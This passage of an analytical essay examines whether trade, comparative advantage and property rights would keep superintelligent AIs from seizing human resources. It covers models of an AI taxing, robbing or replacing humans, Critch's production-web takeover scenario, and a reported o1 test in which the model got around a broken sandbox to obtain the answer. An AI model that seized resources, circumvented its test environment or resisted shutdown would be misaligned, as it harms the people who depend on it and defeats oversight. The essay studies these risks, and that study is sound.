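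These duties would be easier to enforce on an AI that had something to lose. But the penalties must be limited, because fines and restrictions that took away most of what an AI gained from trade would also take away its reason to keep the peace.

### Who are "humans" and "AIs"?

The model has only two players. Salib and Goldstein point out that scholars of war often treat a whole country as one player, and that law coordinates the actions of millions of people. They add that the first human-level AI may be the only one that matters for a while. Its copies could act together if they had identical goals, and its success might discourage investment in competitors. In the interview with Filan, however, Salib says the assumptions of two players and no discounting will both be "false in the real world".

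The idea of a single AI looks doubtful now that several companies are developing comparable models. Even identical copies may not act as one player. Copies that all want to find prime numbers can work together, but they are rivals if each wants to own the most computers.

Having many AIs can make an attack more tempting. Suppose 100 AIs share the gains from trade equally, but any one of them could attack and keep the whole 5,000. An AI that averaged 0.03 from each trade would need 166,667 trades to match that, or a discount factor above 0.999994. Its attack would end trade for the other 99, giving them a good reason to help humans stop it. Whether more AIs make peace safer depends on whether those 99 could act in time.

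The human side also consists of many players. *From Conflict to Coexistence* objects that the first such AI will face particular companies, governments and international institutions, each with its own interests. The article's own account of how war starts depends on this division. A company that shuts down its AI gets the benefit, while everyone else shares the risk of retaliation. If humanity made decisions as one player, it would take the whole risk into account.

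AI rights could stop a company from taking that risk, but only where the law applies. If 20 governments each had an independent 99 percent chance of respecting AI rights, the chance that at least one would break the peace would be 18 percent. An AI might be able to identify one hostile government and keep trading with the other 19. But if it expected the others to join the hostile one, as allies did in 1914, it would have a reason to attack all 20.

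With more than two players, the gains from trade may also cancel out, as they did in the contest for a prize of 90. In the model, the 3 from each trade is a lasting benefit, which makes sense for a vaccine. But if two rival governments each buy better weapons designs from AIs, their gains may never add up to 5,000, however many contracts they sign.

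## What comparative advantage does and does not promise humans

In Salib and Goldstein's model, each trade with a human is worth 3 to the AI, but they concede that their proposal fails if humans run out of things to sell. AIs might buy land, metals and other resources for a while, but after that people would have only their work to offer. The main reason to think human work could keep its value, even if AIs did every job better, is comparative advantage, a principle the economist David Ricardo formalised in 1817.

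A producer has an absolute advantage in a good if it can make the good with fewer resources than others can. It has a comparative advantage if it gives up less of other goods to make it than others do. Suppose an AI and a human can each spend an hour on designs or on repairs.

| | Designs per hour | Repairs per hour | What one repair costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI** | 100 | 50 | 2 designs |
| **Human** | 1 | 2 | ½ design |

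The AI is far better at both jobs, but it gives up 2 designs for each repair it makes, while the human gives up only half a design. The human therefore has the comparative advantage in repairs.

Say the AI needs two repairs. If it does them itself, it spends 2.4 minutes on them and has time left for 96 designs, while the human makes 1 design. If the human does the repairs for 1 design each, the AI makes 100 designs and keeps 98, and the human ends up with 2. Both are better off, as they would be at any rate between half a design and 2 designs per repair.

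Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. It could use some of its computing power to steer robots that maintain its servers, but it would rather use that power to find primes. So it hires people to look after the servers and pays them with something it can produce easily, such as the formula for a vaccine.

### What the theorem assumes

In Ricardo's example, England needs 220 hours of work to make one unit each of cloth and wine, Portugal needs 170, and both can consume more by specialising and trading than by being self-sufficient. The forum post *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that this guarantee depends on each side being free to refuse the trade and live on what it has. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, it would still be efficient to give Portuguese workers the jobs in which they had a comparative advantage, but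 the dictator would decide how much they got to eat. Applied to trade between humans and an AI, the theorem assumes that the AI will respect what humans own, but can't show this.

Trading must also take less time than it saves. Two repairs by a human save the AI 2.4 minutes. If the AI needs longer than that to explain the job and check the result, it does better to make the repairs itself, even if the human works for free.

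Checking can favour machines in another way. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models jobs with several steps, in which a firm can save effort by letting AI do neighbouring steps in one go. The firm may then give AI a step at which a human has the comparative advantage, because giving it to a person would interrupt the chain. However large the human's advantage, there is some combination of neighbouring steps for which the firm still does better by using AI.

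For now, people often check AI's work, which helps them keep their jobs. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), a firm gives a task to AI only if the computing power and the human time for review and correction cost no more in total than paying a person to do the task. If a person paid $30 an hour would take an hour, and reviewing and correcting the AI's version would take 10 minutes at the same wage, the firm will use AI only if the computing power costs $25 or less.

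### How scarce is AI labour?

The AI hired a human because it had only one hour to spend. A second copy of the AI could have done the repairs instead. The economist Noah Smith, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, describes a unit of computing power that can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same time. If only one unit is available, the AI should do the engineering and leave the patient to the human.

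But suppose anyone can rent a second unit for $50, so the AI can see the patient too. The human, who provides a fifth as much value as the AI doctor, could then charge only about $10. Smith replies that abundant AI makes society richer, which increases demand for AI and keeps up the price of using it. That may be true for a time, but the price can't stay far above the cost of producing more computing power unless something limits how much people can produce.

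At present, computing power limits how much work AI can do. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* includes an estimate that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once using frontier models, or billions using efficient open models. By comparison, the world has more than 3 billion human workers.

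AI labour is also getting cheaper quickly. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of performance on tests of maths, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, work that costs $50 today would cost about 30 cents in two years.

An optimistic Econlib essay from May 2026 argues that this probably can't continue, because even transistors as narrow as a carbon atom would make chips only about 140 times as dense as today's. But smaller transistors have not been the main source of progress. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, show that between 2014 and 2023 better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. Algorithms have limits too, but nobody knows how close those limits are.

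### Wages and rent

Even if all these assumptions hold, they do not determine the size of the wage. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* argues that humans could keep a comparative advantage in a few remaining tasks but earn a fraction of today's pay. Whether a wage of 2 designs an hour is enough to live on depends on what food, heating and housing cost.

Suppose the land and energy that keep the human alive for that hour could instead run the AI for a tenth of an hour. The AI could make 10 designs in that time, so it would pay up to 10 designs for the land and energy. The human's work earns 2 designs, or 4 at the highest price the AI would accept. A human who owns nothing therefore can't outbid the AI for the land and energy they need to live, although the trade in repairs still benefits both of them.

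An owner is in a much better position. Someone with two such plots can live on one and rent out the other for up to 10 designs an hour, five times the wage. Someone with one plot can live on it and keep the wage of 2 designs an hour as extra income.

Now suppose the AI becomes ten times faster at both jobs. It still gives up 2 designs for each repair, so the human has the same comparative advantage and can earn the same wage. But the land and energy are now worth 100 designs, and the gap between rent and wage has grown from 8 designs to 98.

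Salib and Goldstein recognise this danger. They conclude that trade can last if AIs are short of something that people hardly use and always have a valuable use for more of it. People don't need AI chips to survive, so an AI that is short of chips gains by hiring people and paying them in energy. An AI that is short of energy has the opposite incentive, because feeding a worker uses energy it needs.

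Making chips also takes energy and land, so the distinction may not last. Smith is hopeful because the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little, which suggests that factors other than energy limit the supply of chips. But when reposting the essay in 2026, Smith stressed that good jobs depend on such limits and called for laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that humans need.

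Horses lost out in this way. They kept a comparative advantage in pulling things after motor vehicles arrived, and their feed even became cheaper. But, as Smith explains, keeping horses took up city land and people's time, which were worth more in other uses. Europe now has about 90 percent fewer horses than in 1890.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues that Ricardo's theory never applied to horses, because they didn't trade with their owners and couldn't opt out. They also couldn't own property, such as a stable in central London, which would have let them live very well on the rent.

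### Why human work might last

The best-paid human jobs may be those where people keep an absolute advantage. Salib and Goldstein suggest that robots may remain worse than human hands at some delicate tasks, and that AI may be slow to learn jobs that have little training data. They add, more speculatively, that AIs trained on human writing might prefer to have people do certain things. They don't expect these advantages to last forever.

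Tasks that AI cannot do could be very valuable while they last. If AI can do some essential tasks but not others, all workers move to the remaining ones, where *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that their labour will be scarce and highly paid. In a related effect, which economists call Baumol's cost disease, people spend more of their income on things that still require human time as machines make most goods cheaper. But if AI can do every essential task, the paper predicts that human input will become irrelevant in the limit.

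Workers' pay can also rise while their share of income falls. If an economy produces 100 units and workers receive 60, automation that triples output but cuts their share to 30 percent raises their income to 90. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) prove that wages in a competitive economy are highest at a particular labour share of income. As long as labour's share is above that level, more automation raises wages while reducing the share.

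History gives some support to the optimists, but it offers no close precedent for a future in which AI can do everything. Machines have taken over most of the work people did in 1800, yet wages are far higher and workers still receive a large share of all income. The number of people competing for jobs has also grown enormously without making ordinary workers' labor worthless. But past machines left many tasks that only humans could do, and new workers were also customers who needed food and houses.

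### Restrepo's model

The Yale economist Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, studies that future directly. In the model, the amount of any kind of work that gets done is

*X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*

Here *L* is human labour, *Q* is the computing power devoted to the work, and *α* is the computing power it takes to replace one unit of human labour. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means that *α* is finite for every kind of work. This includes therapy, because Restrepo assumes that enough computing power can make up for the missing human touch. Restrepo also assumes that the total supply of computing power grows without limit.

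Restrepo then divides work into two categories. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, must expand for the economy to keep growing (otherwise its price rises without limit). Supplementary work, such as hospitality or crafts, can stay at a fixed level without limiting growth. Eventually AI does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human.

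This is consistent with Ricardo's theory, which, as Restrepo points out, requires only one of the two partners to specialise. A much larger partner produces both goods and sets their relative price. People can make only so many repairs, so if a growing economy needs ever more of them, AIs have to make repairs as well, even though their comparative advantage is in designs.

In the example, a repair would then cost 2 designs, because that is what it costs the AI to make one. The human would earn 4 designs an hour, the whole gain from trade. This equals the output of 0.04 hours of AI time, the time the AI would need for the same two repairs. In general, a person's wage can't exceed

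*W* = *A* × *CEU*

where *CEU*, for "compute-equivalent units", is the computing power needed to replace the person in the hardest task for AI among those the person can do, and *A* is what a unit of computing power produces. If people asked for more, employers would use computers instead. Jobs that AI never takes over pay even less than this limit, because cheap human labour is what makes it pointless to automate them.

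People therefore keep their jobs and their wages but not their share of income. With one AI for each human, total output is worth 104 designs an hour, of which the human earns 4, or 3.8 percent. With 100 AIs for each human, the human still earns 4 designs an hour, but that is 0.04 percent of the total. As computing power grows, labour's share approaches zero and nearly all income goes to the owners of computing power.

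*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* calls a labour share of zero an extreme case that requires special conditions, such as machines and labour being perfectly interchangeable. Restrepo's first equation assumes this, because a fixed amount of computing power can always replace an hour of work. Thompson and colleagues doubt that machines can replace people in this way in sport, where people pay to watch human struggle and achievement. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives physical tasks separate, higher automation costs and finds that labour's share can then stay above zero, however much computing power grows.

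Fortune (2026) reported Restrepo's paper as an argument that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough, but Restrepo calls this only an "intriguing possibility". If that happened, people would keep those jobs, but their wages wouldn't rise.

How suddenly wages adjust depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, AI takes over tasks gradually and workers have time to move to other work. If the limit is a lack of better algorithms, a discovery can eliminate a skill's wage premium as soon as AI can do the last task requiring that skill.

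### Could wages fall below subsistence?

Restrepo argues that workers as a group can't earn less than they did before AGI. If they earned less, some of them could move to a zone without AI, work as people used to, and produce the equivalent of their old wages. That would be more than they were adding to the AI economy, so in an efficient market they would already have moved.

This argument requires computing power and human skill to be the only scarce resources. If land and energy are scarce too, people in the zone have to outbid AIs for them, which in the example would take 10 designs an hour. Restrepo accepts this but expects the problem to be limited, partly because AGI could help expand the supply of land and energy.

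Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, takes scarce land and energy as the starting point. The argument uses a standard formula in which output depends on labour, capital such as factories and roads, and land. Suppose their exponents in the formula are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Wages are then proportional to

*A* × labour^(−0.4) × capital^0.3 × land^0.1

where *A* now stands for the level of technology. If AI multiplies the labour supply by 1,000 and nothing else changes, wages fall by 94 percent. If capital also grows 1,000-fold, they fall by half, because land hasn't grown. Technology would only have to double to make up for this.

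Barnett therefore thinks that wages may well rise for many years after AGI arrives. But technology can't improve forever, because even productivity growth of 1 percent a year would multiply output per worker by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding more AIs lowers wages.

In an economy without AI, wages can't stay below what people need to survive, since workers would die and the shortage of labour would push pay back up. But AIs that need less energy than a human would keep working at lower wages. Barnett guesses that human wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These odds depend on how fast capital and technology grow compared with the number of AIs, and can't be derived from the formula.

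Even if land were not scarce, full automation could leave today's workers worse off. Thompson and colleagues note that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation at all. Modern workers already use many machines, so they could end up better paid than people before automation but worse paid than they are now.

Low wages need not mean poverty. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, predict that full automation will make most people much better off even as wages collapse, because people also have income from investments. The three wrote this for Mechanize, which sells to AI developers, but they are right to distinguish wages from total income. Restrepo likewise finds that the combined income from wages and land would still rise, though a family that owns a farm would benefit more than one that rents a flat.

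People without property would need a share of someone else's. Restrepo mentions a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and distributing what it earns. Smith's limits on data centres would instead protect people as workers, by keeping AI from bidding for everything they need. In the example, reserving the land and energy for the human who does repairs reduces output by 6 designs an hour, because the AI could have made 10 designs with them and the two repairs save it only 4. The landowner can then charge at most the 2 designs that the human earns, instead of 10. If the AI became ten times faster, the loss would rise to 96 designs, and landowners would have much more to gain from getting the limit lifted.

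## When a stronger AI would trade and when it would take

A landowner can live on rent only if the tenant pays it. If an AI could seize the land without consequences, comparative advantage wouldn't determine whether it paid rent or took the land. The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models this choice for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Thompson's AI doesn't care about human welfare and wants to make as many paperclips as it can. To make them, it needs zinc that humans own.

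Thompson starts with humans who can defend themselves, then takes their defences away. The table shows what might restrain the AI in each situation, and what the AI does if the restraint works.

| Situation | What can hold the AI back | What it then does |
|---|---|---|
| Humans can punish theft | The penalty | Buys the zinc |
| Humans can flee to a rival AI | Losing future zinc to the rival | Takes part of the zinc every round |
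| One AI rules for the long term | Humans producing less in future | Takes part of the zinc every round |
| The AI has one chance to take | Humans not having produced the zinc yet | Pays in advance |

### Humans who can punish or flee

Humans who can punish theft take back the zinc and then fine the AI or cut off its electricity or internet access, so the AI would rather buy zinc than steal it. But humans will punish a theft only if they lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it. If they lose 3 from a theft and would lose 5 by punishing it, they will tolerate it, and an AI that foresees this will steal. Thompson compares this to the crime that societies tolerate because stopping all of it would be too expensive. The model covers only one theft, however. An AI that could steal 3 a hundred times would take 300, so humans would have good reason to punish the first theft even at a loss.

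Next, Thompson considers an AI that is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby, each controlling its own territory. If the AI ever takes all the zinc, humans move part of their production to a rival's territory and never bring it back. The AI can avoid this by taking a moderate amount each round.

Let *S* be the AI's payoff from taking everything once, *s* what is left for it to take in each later round, and *T* its payoff from moderate taking. With a discount factor of δ, taking everything is worth *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ) in total, and moderate taking is worth *T*/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging shows that the AI will restrain itself if

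δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

If *S* is 10, *T* is 4 and *s* is 1, moderate taking is worth at least as much as taking everything only when the discount factor δ is at least 6/9, or about 0.67. At a δ of 0.9, moderate taking is worth 40 and taking everything is worth 19. At 0.5, they are worth 8 and 11. The threshold is much lower than the 0.9994 in Salib and Goldstein's model because taking everything yields as much as two and a half rounds of moderate taking, whereas a successful attack in their model is worth 1,667 trades.

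Fleeing to a rival AI helps humans only if the rival takes less. Thompson suggests the rival might need less zinc or be kinder. A patient rival would also have its own reason to hold back, but if all the AIs were impatient, humans would have nowhere better to go. Humans must also be able to leave, which is harder for a farmer, who can't move a field, than for a factory owner, who can move machines. A strong AI might also close its borders, much as feudal lords tied serfs to the land.

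### A single ruler

Humans have no escape if one AI is far stronger than the others, or if the AIs collude. Thompson finds that the same condition for restraint applies even then, because people who lose everything have no reason to keep producing a surplus. The idea comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler who expects to stay in power has an "encompassing interest" in what his subjects produce. A patient AI would therefore tax humans instead of robbing them, and might pay for their health care and education. Thompson accepts that the same logic also describes a rational slave owner.

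The AI never trades in this situation, or in the one where humans can flee. Thompson assumes that buying zinc is worth less to it per round than moderate taking, or even than *s*, the small amount it could seize after driving people away. Humans survive because the AI taxes them.

The condition also puts no upper limit on the tax. If the AI could take 8 in every round without reducing production, it would, and a discount factor of only 0.22 would be enough to keep it from taking everything. People might produce more if the AI promised to limit its share, and Thompson suggests that the AI could gain by committing to a fixed tax schedule or a cap. But nobody could enforce that promise, so humans would still depend on the AI's patience.

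Thompson expects an AI to be very patient because it has no natural lifespan and people can back it up. But if a newer model has a 50% chance of replacing it in each round, its discount factor can't be higher than 0.5, no matter how long its files last, and with the numbers above it would take everything.

### Refusing to produce

An AI might have only one chance to take anything, for example when several AIs can reach the same zinc and each expects the others to take whatever it leaves. Although competition protects humans when each AI controls its own territory, it makes AIs more likely to take from them when several AIs share a territory.

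Humans can respond by producing only what they need to live on. Since there is then almost nothing to steal, the AI must either ignore humans or pay them in advance for zinc. Suppose the zinc would be worth 5 to the AI on delivery, and the AI could gain 4 by spending its effort elsewhere. It will pay in advance if its discount factor for the wait is at least 4/5. If it is less patient, it leaves humans alone and they live at subsistence. Thompson adapts this idea from Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

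The model's payoffs suggest that humans are better off here than under a single ruler, although Thompson says they are worse off. A patient AI pays for the zinc here, while a ruler pays nothing. Humans do better because they can decide how much to produce, a choice the model doesn't give them under a single ruler.

The proposal has two weaknesses. An AI strong enough to steal zinc could also take back its payment when it came to collect the zinc, but the model ends before then. People would be wise to ask for something they could use up immediately, such as medicine. The AI could also threaten to hurt people who refused to work, and *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that nobody has to compensate people they can force to produce.

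### An AI that can replace its makers

Thompson concludes that humans face the worst outcome only if the AI is impatient and they can neither punish nor escape it. This assumes that the AI needs what humans produce, which Thompson defends in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage. But an AI that can build machines to do the work may value anything humans make less than the land and energy they use.

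Suppose the AI can seize everything for 10, as before, and immediately spend 20 on machines that use the seized land and produce 5 in every later round. The table compares this with taxing humans and with seizing everything without building machines.

| Discount factor | Take everything | Tax humans | Take everything and build machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 8 | −5 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 40 | 35 |
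| 0.99 | 109 | 400 | 485 |

The AI taxes humans only if its discount factor is between about 0.67 and 0.93. It robs them if the factor is lower and replaces them if it is higher. Patience protects humans in Thompson's model but endangers them here, because a patient AI is willing to buy machines that take a long time to recover their cost.

If the AI could put the machines on other land, it would have no such reason to get rid of humans, because it could collect 4 in taxes as well as the 5 from the machines. Humans are in danger when they and the machines need the same land or energy.

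Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans. It would have little reason to steal from them, but it might harm them by accident, for example through pollution. Humans could then pay it to stop, and greater harm would give them more reason to do so. But they may lack the means to pay an AI that has no use for human products. It might accept land or energy as payment, but it could also take them without trading.

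### Would an AI treat us like ants?

People who doubt that AIs would trade with humans sometimes point out that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, replies that the weakness of ants has little to do with why we don't. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, keep other insects off crops and repair cracks that people can't reach. Grace estimates that a million ants eat about $3 worth of sugar a day and could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5 a day, while human cleaners cost about $35 an hour. We can't get these services by force, since killing the ants would get us only dirt and crumbs.

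In Grace's view, we don't trade with ants because we can't communicate with them. If we could, both sides would benefit from even a simple deal in which the ants leave the kitchen and we put a plate of honey in the garden. AIs can already talk to us, so this obstacle wouldn't stop them from trading with humans.

But communication also makes threats possible. Someone who could talk to ants might offer them honey for cleaning the pipes, or might threaten to flood the nest if they refused. Ants are also in a better position than humans in one respect, because an ant nest takes up very little of what people want, while humans occupy land and use energy that an AI could put to other uses.

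Grace also acknowledges that ants can do many things we can't, while AIs may eventually be able to do everything humans can. Grace argues that this needn't happen as soon as AIs become very powerful, and that people might remain useful in many niches for a while.

Communication may also become harder as AIs advance. In the interview about AI property rights, Filan suggests that explaining a useful task to a human could become too slow to be worth an AI's trouble. Assadi replies that a man selling ice cream on a beach may not understand Amazon's corporate structure or software, but Amazon doesn't take his ice cream. Taking it would be illegal, so the example shows that the law can protect people from a far more sophisticated company. Assadi accepts that this works only if both sides started out in the same system of property rights.

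In his post *But why would the AI kill us?*, written partly in response to Grace, Nate Soares asks whether an AI indifferent to humans might leave us alone because it had no particular reason to kill us. He answers that it would destroy all sentient life on Earth.

### The price of a little sunlight

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher and Soares's co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, responds in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* to the hope that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth intercepts about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for Earth would mean giving up that fraction of the light. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault wouldn't send a stranger $77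 just because he could easily afford it.

Yudkowsky compares Earth trading for its sunlight to selling Arnault a cookie for $77. Arnault wouldn't pay that much if he could buy a cookie for less elsewhere, even if the cookie were worth more than $77 to him. Similarly, Earth would need to use its sunlight to produce more of what the AI values than the AI could produce with the same light, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if Earth could do this. *Resources for Chapter 5*, an online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the more general claim that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

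Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to the European conquest of America. Both sides could gain by trading, but the work of Native Americans wasn't necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land they lived on.

If an AI can use resources much more productively than humans can, trying to seize them may be worthwhile even with a small chance of success. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* imagines a person who can make a hundred cat videos a day, in a universe that lasts only one day. The AI could make so many more with the same resources that it would try to seize them even if its chance of success were one in fifty thousand. The post acknowledges that the AI would hold back if it expected to lose more than it gained by trying.

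An AI could also be content with a few gigawatts and leave the rest. Yudkowsky doubts that companies would stop at such an AI. He argues that they want systems that can solve very hard problems, such as curing cancer, and that training for this rewards persistence. In a security test of OpenAI's 2024 model o1, the program it was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, started a new copy of the program and made it reveal the answer. This shows how far a model may go to finish a task, but it is weaker evidence that an AI would want ever more resources for itself.

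The comparison with Arnault is imperfect because Earth already gets its sunlight. The AI would be taking something from people rather than refusing them a gift, and Arnault doesn't steal $77 from strangers even though he won't give it to them. The comparison works only if nobody can stop the AI or make it regret taking the light.

Yudkowsky also points out that keeping humanity alive would take little energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. If a superintelligence cared about humans even slightly, this small energy requirement would be a strong reason to keep us alive, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect it not to care at all.

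### The fear of being next

Assadi (2025), in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that AIs would have a reason to leave human property alone even if they didn't care about humans and human labour were worthless. If a group of AIs seized everything humans owned, every other AI would wonder whether it would be next. Others would also have less reason to work and invest, so there would be less to buy. Humans could therefore live entirely on rents and investments. The AIs would keep the peace to protect their own property, rather than because they want to trade with humans, as in Salib and Goldstein's proposal.

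The risk needed to deter AIs from seizing human wealth depends on how much humans own. Suppose humans own a share *h* of all wealth, and the AIs seize it and divide it in proportion to what they already own. Each AI's wealth is then multiplied by 1/(1 − *h*). If the seizure adds a probability *q* that an AI will later lose everything itself, its expected wealth is (1 − *q*)/(1 − *h*) times what it was before. Taking part therefore lowers its expected wealth if *q* is greater than *h*. An added risk of 6 percent would protect humans who owned 5 percent of all wealth, but if they owned half, the risk would have to exceed 50 percent.

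So this fear protects human property best when that property is a small part of the total. If humans had only Earth's sunlight, an added risk of one in two billion would be enough to deter an AI from taking it. Yudkowsky's point that even tiny amounts are worth taking therefore holds only if taking them is almost perfectly safe.

Assadi's main illustration is Alaska, whose private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they could easily win a war if Alaskans resisted. Assadi thinks the biggest reason they don't is that nobody would trust property rights afterwards. But Filan points out that Alaskans would put up a fight, and that people in other states can easily imagine themselves in the same position. Alaskans also do useful work. These other reasons make it hard to tell how much of Alaskans'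 safety comes from the fear of setting a precedent.

Assadi also cites the Bolsheviks' policy of "War Communism" from 1918 to 1921, when they nationalised industry and seized peasants' crops. In the interview, Assadi says industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the policy can't account for the whole collapse. The Bolsheviks took food from the peasants who grew it, which gave the peasants less reason to grow more. Taking property from owners who do no work wouldn't have that effect.

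### Who would feel threatened?

Filan's central objection is that AIs could distinguish owners who do useful work from owners who don't. A working AI wouldn't feel threatened if the others took property only from owners who don't. Assadi replies that the AIs doing useful work today will later become obsolete. If newer models keep replacing older ones, each AI will want a rule that protects its savings after it can no longer earn.

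This works as long as AIs keep improving. Filan suggests that progress might end one day, leaving some AIs that nothing better could ever replace. Assadi answers that even these AIs might need weaker ones, which could respond to an attack on humans by refusing to work for the same wages.

Filan then imagines that the strongest AIs do 60 percent of the work and weaker ones do the rest. The strongest could destroy the weaker AIs and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Humans who conquered Alaska couldn't fill it with copies of themselves, so conquest may be more tempting for AIs than for humans. Assadi thinks the weaker AIs could destroy their own computers first. If small models were the cheapest way to do simple work, the victors would also have to build new small models anyway.

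Assadi accepts that three kinds of alternative to the present system could leave humans unprotected. In one, a single AI becomes so dominant that it needs nobody else, and there are no other AIs whose trust it could lose. Assadi puts the chance of the kind of runaway software improvement that could produce such an AI at only 5 to 10 percent, partly because the supply of chips would be fixed and AI developers would have to generate all the data themselves. That estimate is about a year old, and AI has advanced very quickly since.

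AIs might also become so good at coordinating that they don't need property rights to deal with one another. Assadi doubts this, because even perfectly rational parties may hide information or break promises. They might jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces their agreement, but one party could secretly build in a weakness. Filan replies that humans have abilities, such as language, that let them cooperate in ways other animals can't, and that it would be a strange coincidence if no further leap of this kind were possible.

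AIs might adopt a rule that protects the property of AIs but not of humans. Assadi sees no reason why the line should fall there, since mixed groups of humans and AIs could also form. Denying AIs rights would make that line more likely, because it would give them a common grievance. But people have long drawn a similar line between themselves and animals. Filan notes that people still kill pigs, even though more powerful AIs might one day treat humans the same way. Assadi answers that most people have never thought about this, whereas AIs will know that better AIs are coming. Filan points out that people who work on AI risk have thought about it more than almost anyone, and most of them aren't vegetarians.

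### What conquerors took

Since no superintelligence exists, both sides look to the history of conquest. Assadi argues that even overwhelming victors usually left people some of their property. Some Indian royal houses, for example, kept their lands throughout British rule. In the interview, Assadi adds that the Mongols planned to kill the people of China and turn the country into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the Chinese instead. The Chinese survived because the Mongols valued their taxes more than the pasture. Thompson's single ruler faces the same choice between killing people and taxing them.

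The Cherokees kept much less. According to Assadi, Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming so they could live on perhaps a tenth of their land and sell the rest, partly under force. The Cherokees adopted it, but white settlers invaded their land anyway, and Andrew Jackson's government removed them to Oklahoma. Assadi thinks this was unjust and also bad for the United States, because other tribes then had little reason to trust its promises and fought harder.

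But non-Native Americans didn't conclude that their own farms would be taken next. They went on buying and selling land, including land taken from the Cherokees. A rule that protected only insiders was therefore stable enough for them to prosper. The Cherokees would have lost most of their land even under the policy that Assadi considers rational.

Filan also sees in this history a warning that one AI seizing human property could make other seizures more likely. If each of 100 independent AIs had only a 0.5 percent chance of starting, the chance that at least one would is 39 percent. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning, but suggests that AIs might police one another to protect the system. Assadi says the United States should have stopped the settlers in the same way, but Filan replies that it would have had trouble policing its own president.

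Assadi regards Tasmania as the clearest case in which total expropriation may have served the conquerors' interests. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago. Its small population gradually lost much of its technology, though scholars dispute how much. Europeans arrived around 1800, killed many Tasmanians, and moved the survivors to a penal settlement, where most died. Assadi attributes the outcome to the enormous gap between the two groups and to the lack of any shared system of property or authority through which they could negotiate.

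Filan expects the gap between AIs and humans to become that large eventually. Assadi agrees, but thinks that by then humans and AIs could have lived under the same property system for a long time. This makes the speed of AI progress crucial. Assadi would put the risk of a disaster such as human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10 percent even if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they didn't. Most of the risk that remains with property rights comes from one AI, or a tightly coordinated group, overtaking the rest of the economy so quickly that it never has to depend on anyone else's property being safe.

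## How humans could lose ground although every AI keeps its deals

Humans could also lose their place in the economy without any AI seizing their property or breaking a contract. In the 2021 forum post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how this could happen through a "production web" of automated companies that trade with one another.

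### The production web

Critch tells the story in several versions. As an argument, it has six premises:

1. Companies that let AI make their decisions work faster than companies that wait for human managers, so the others must automate too or fall behind.
2. Automated companies also negotiate faster, so they trade more and more with each other. Eventually the companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing can supply each other with everything they need.
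3. Human institutions can't keep up. Regulators lose track of the transactions, countries with strict rules lose business to countries with looser ones, and courts find no harm to consumers because goods are so cheap.
4. The companies' AIs pursue whatever goals they acquired when developers trained them to run productive businesses. These goals differ from human well-being, but the difference is hard to see while the companies still need to please people.
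5. By the time people are sure of the difference, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down.
6. The companies keep producing, and gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which humans need and machines don't.

Humanity then dies out, although nobody planned it. Until the last stages, most people benefit. Customers pay very low prices, and workers who lose their jobs receive generous retirement packages. Each contract is a positive-sum inner game for the companies that sign it, but the loss of water and oxygen is an externality that falls on everyone.

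Critch expects the same ending no matter which company takes which step. In one version of the story, companies automate management first, and in another they automate engineering first. Companies may abandon slow human banks for digital currencies, or some banks may automate themselves and keep the business. Faster competitors replace anyone who is too slow, so the work gets automated in every version. Critch concludes that fixing or closing one company wouldn't be enough and that people would also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

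These variations show that the order of events may not matter much. But they can't support the premises that every version shares, including the premise that the companies' goals differ from what humans want.

### What would an aligned company do?

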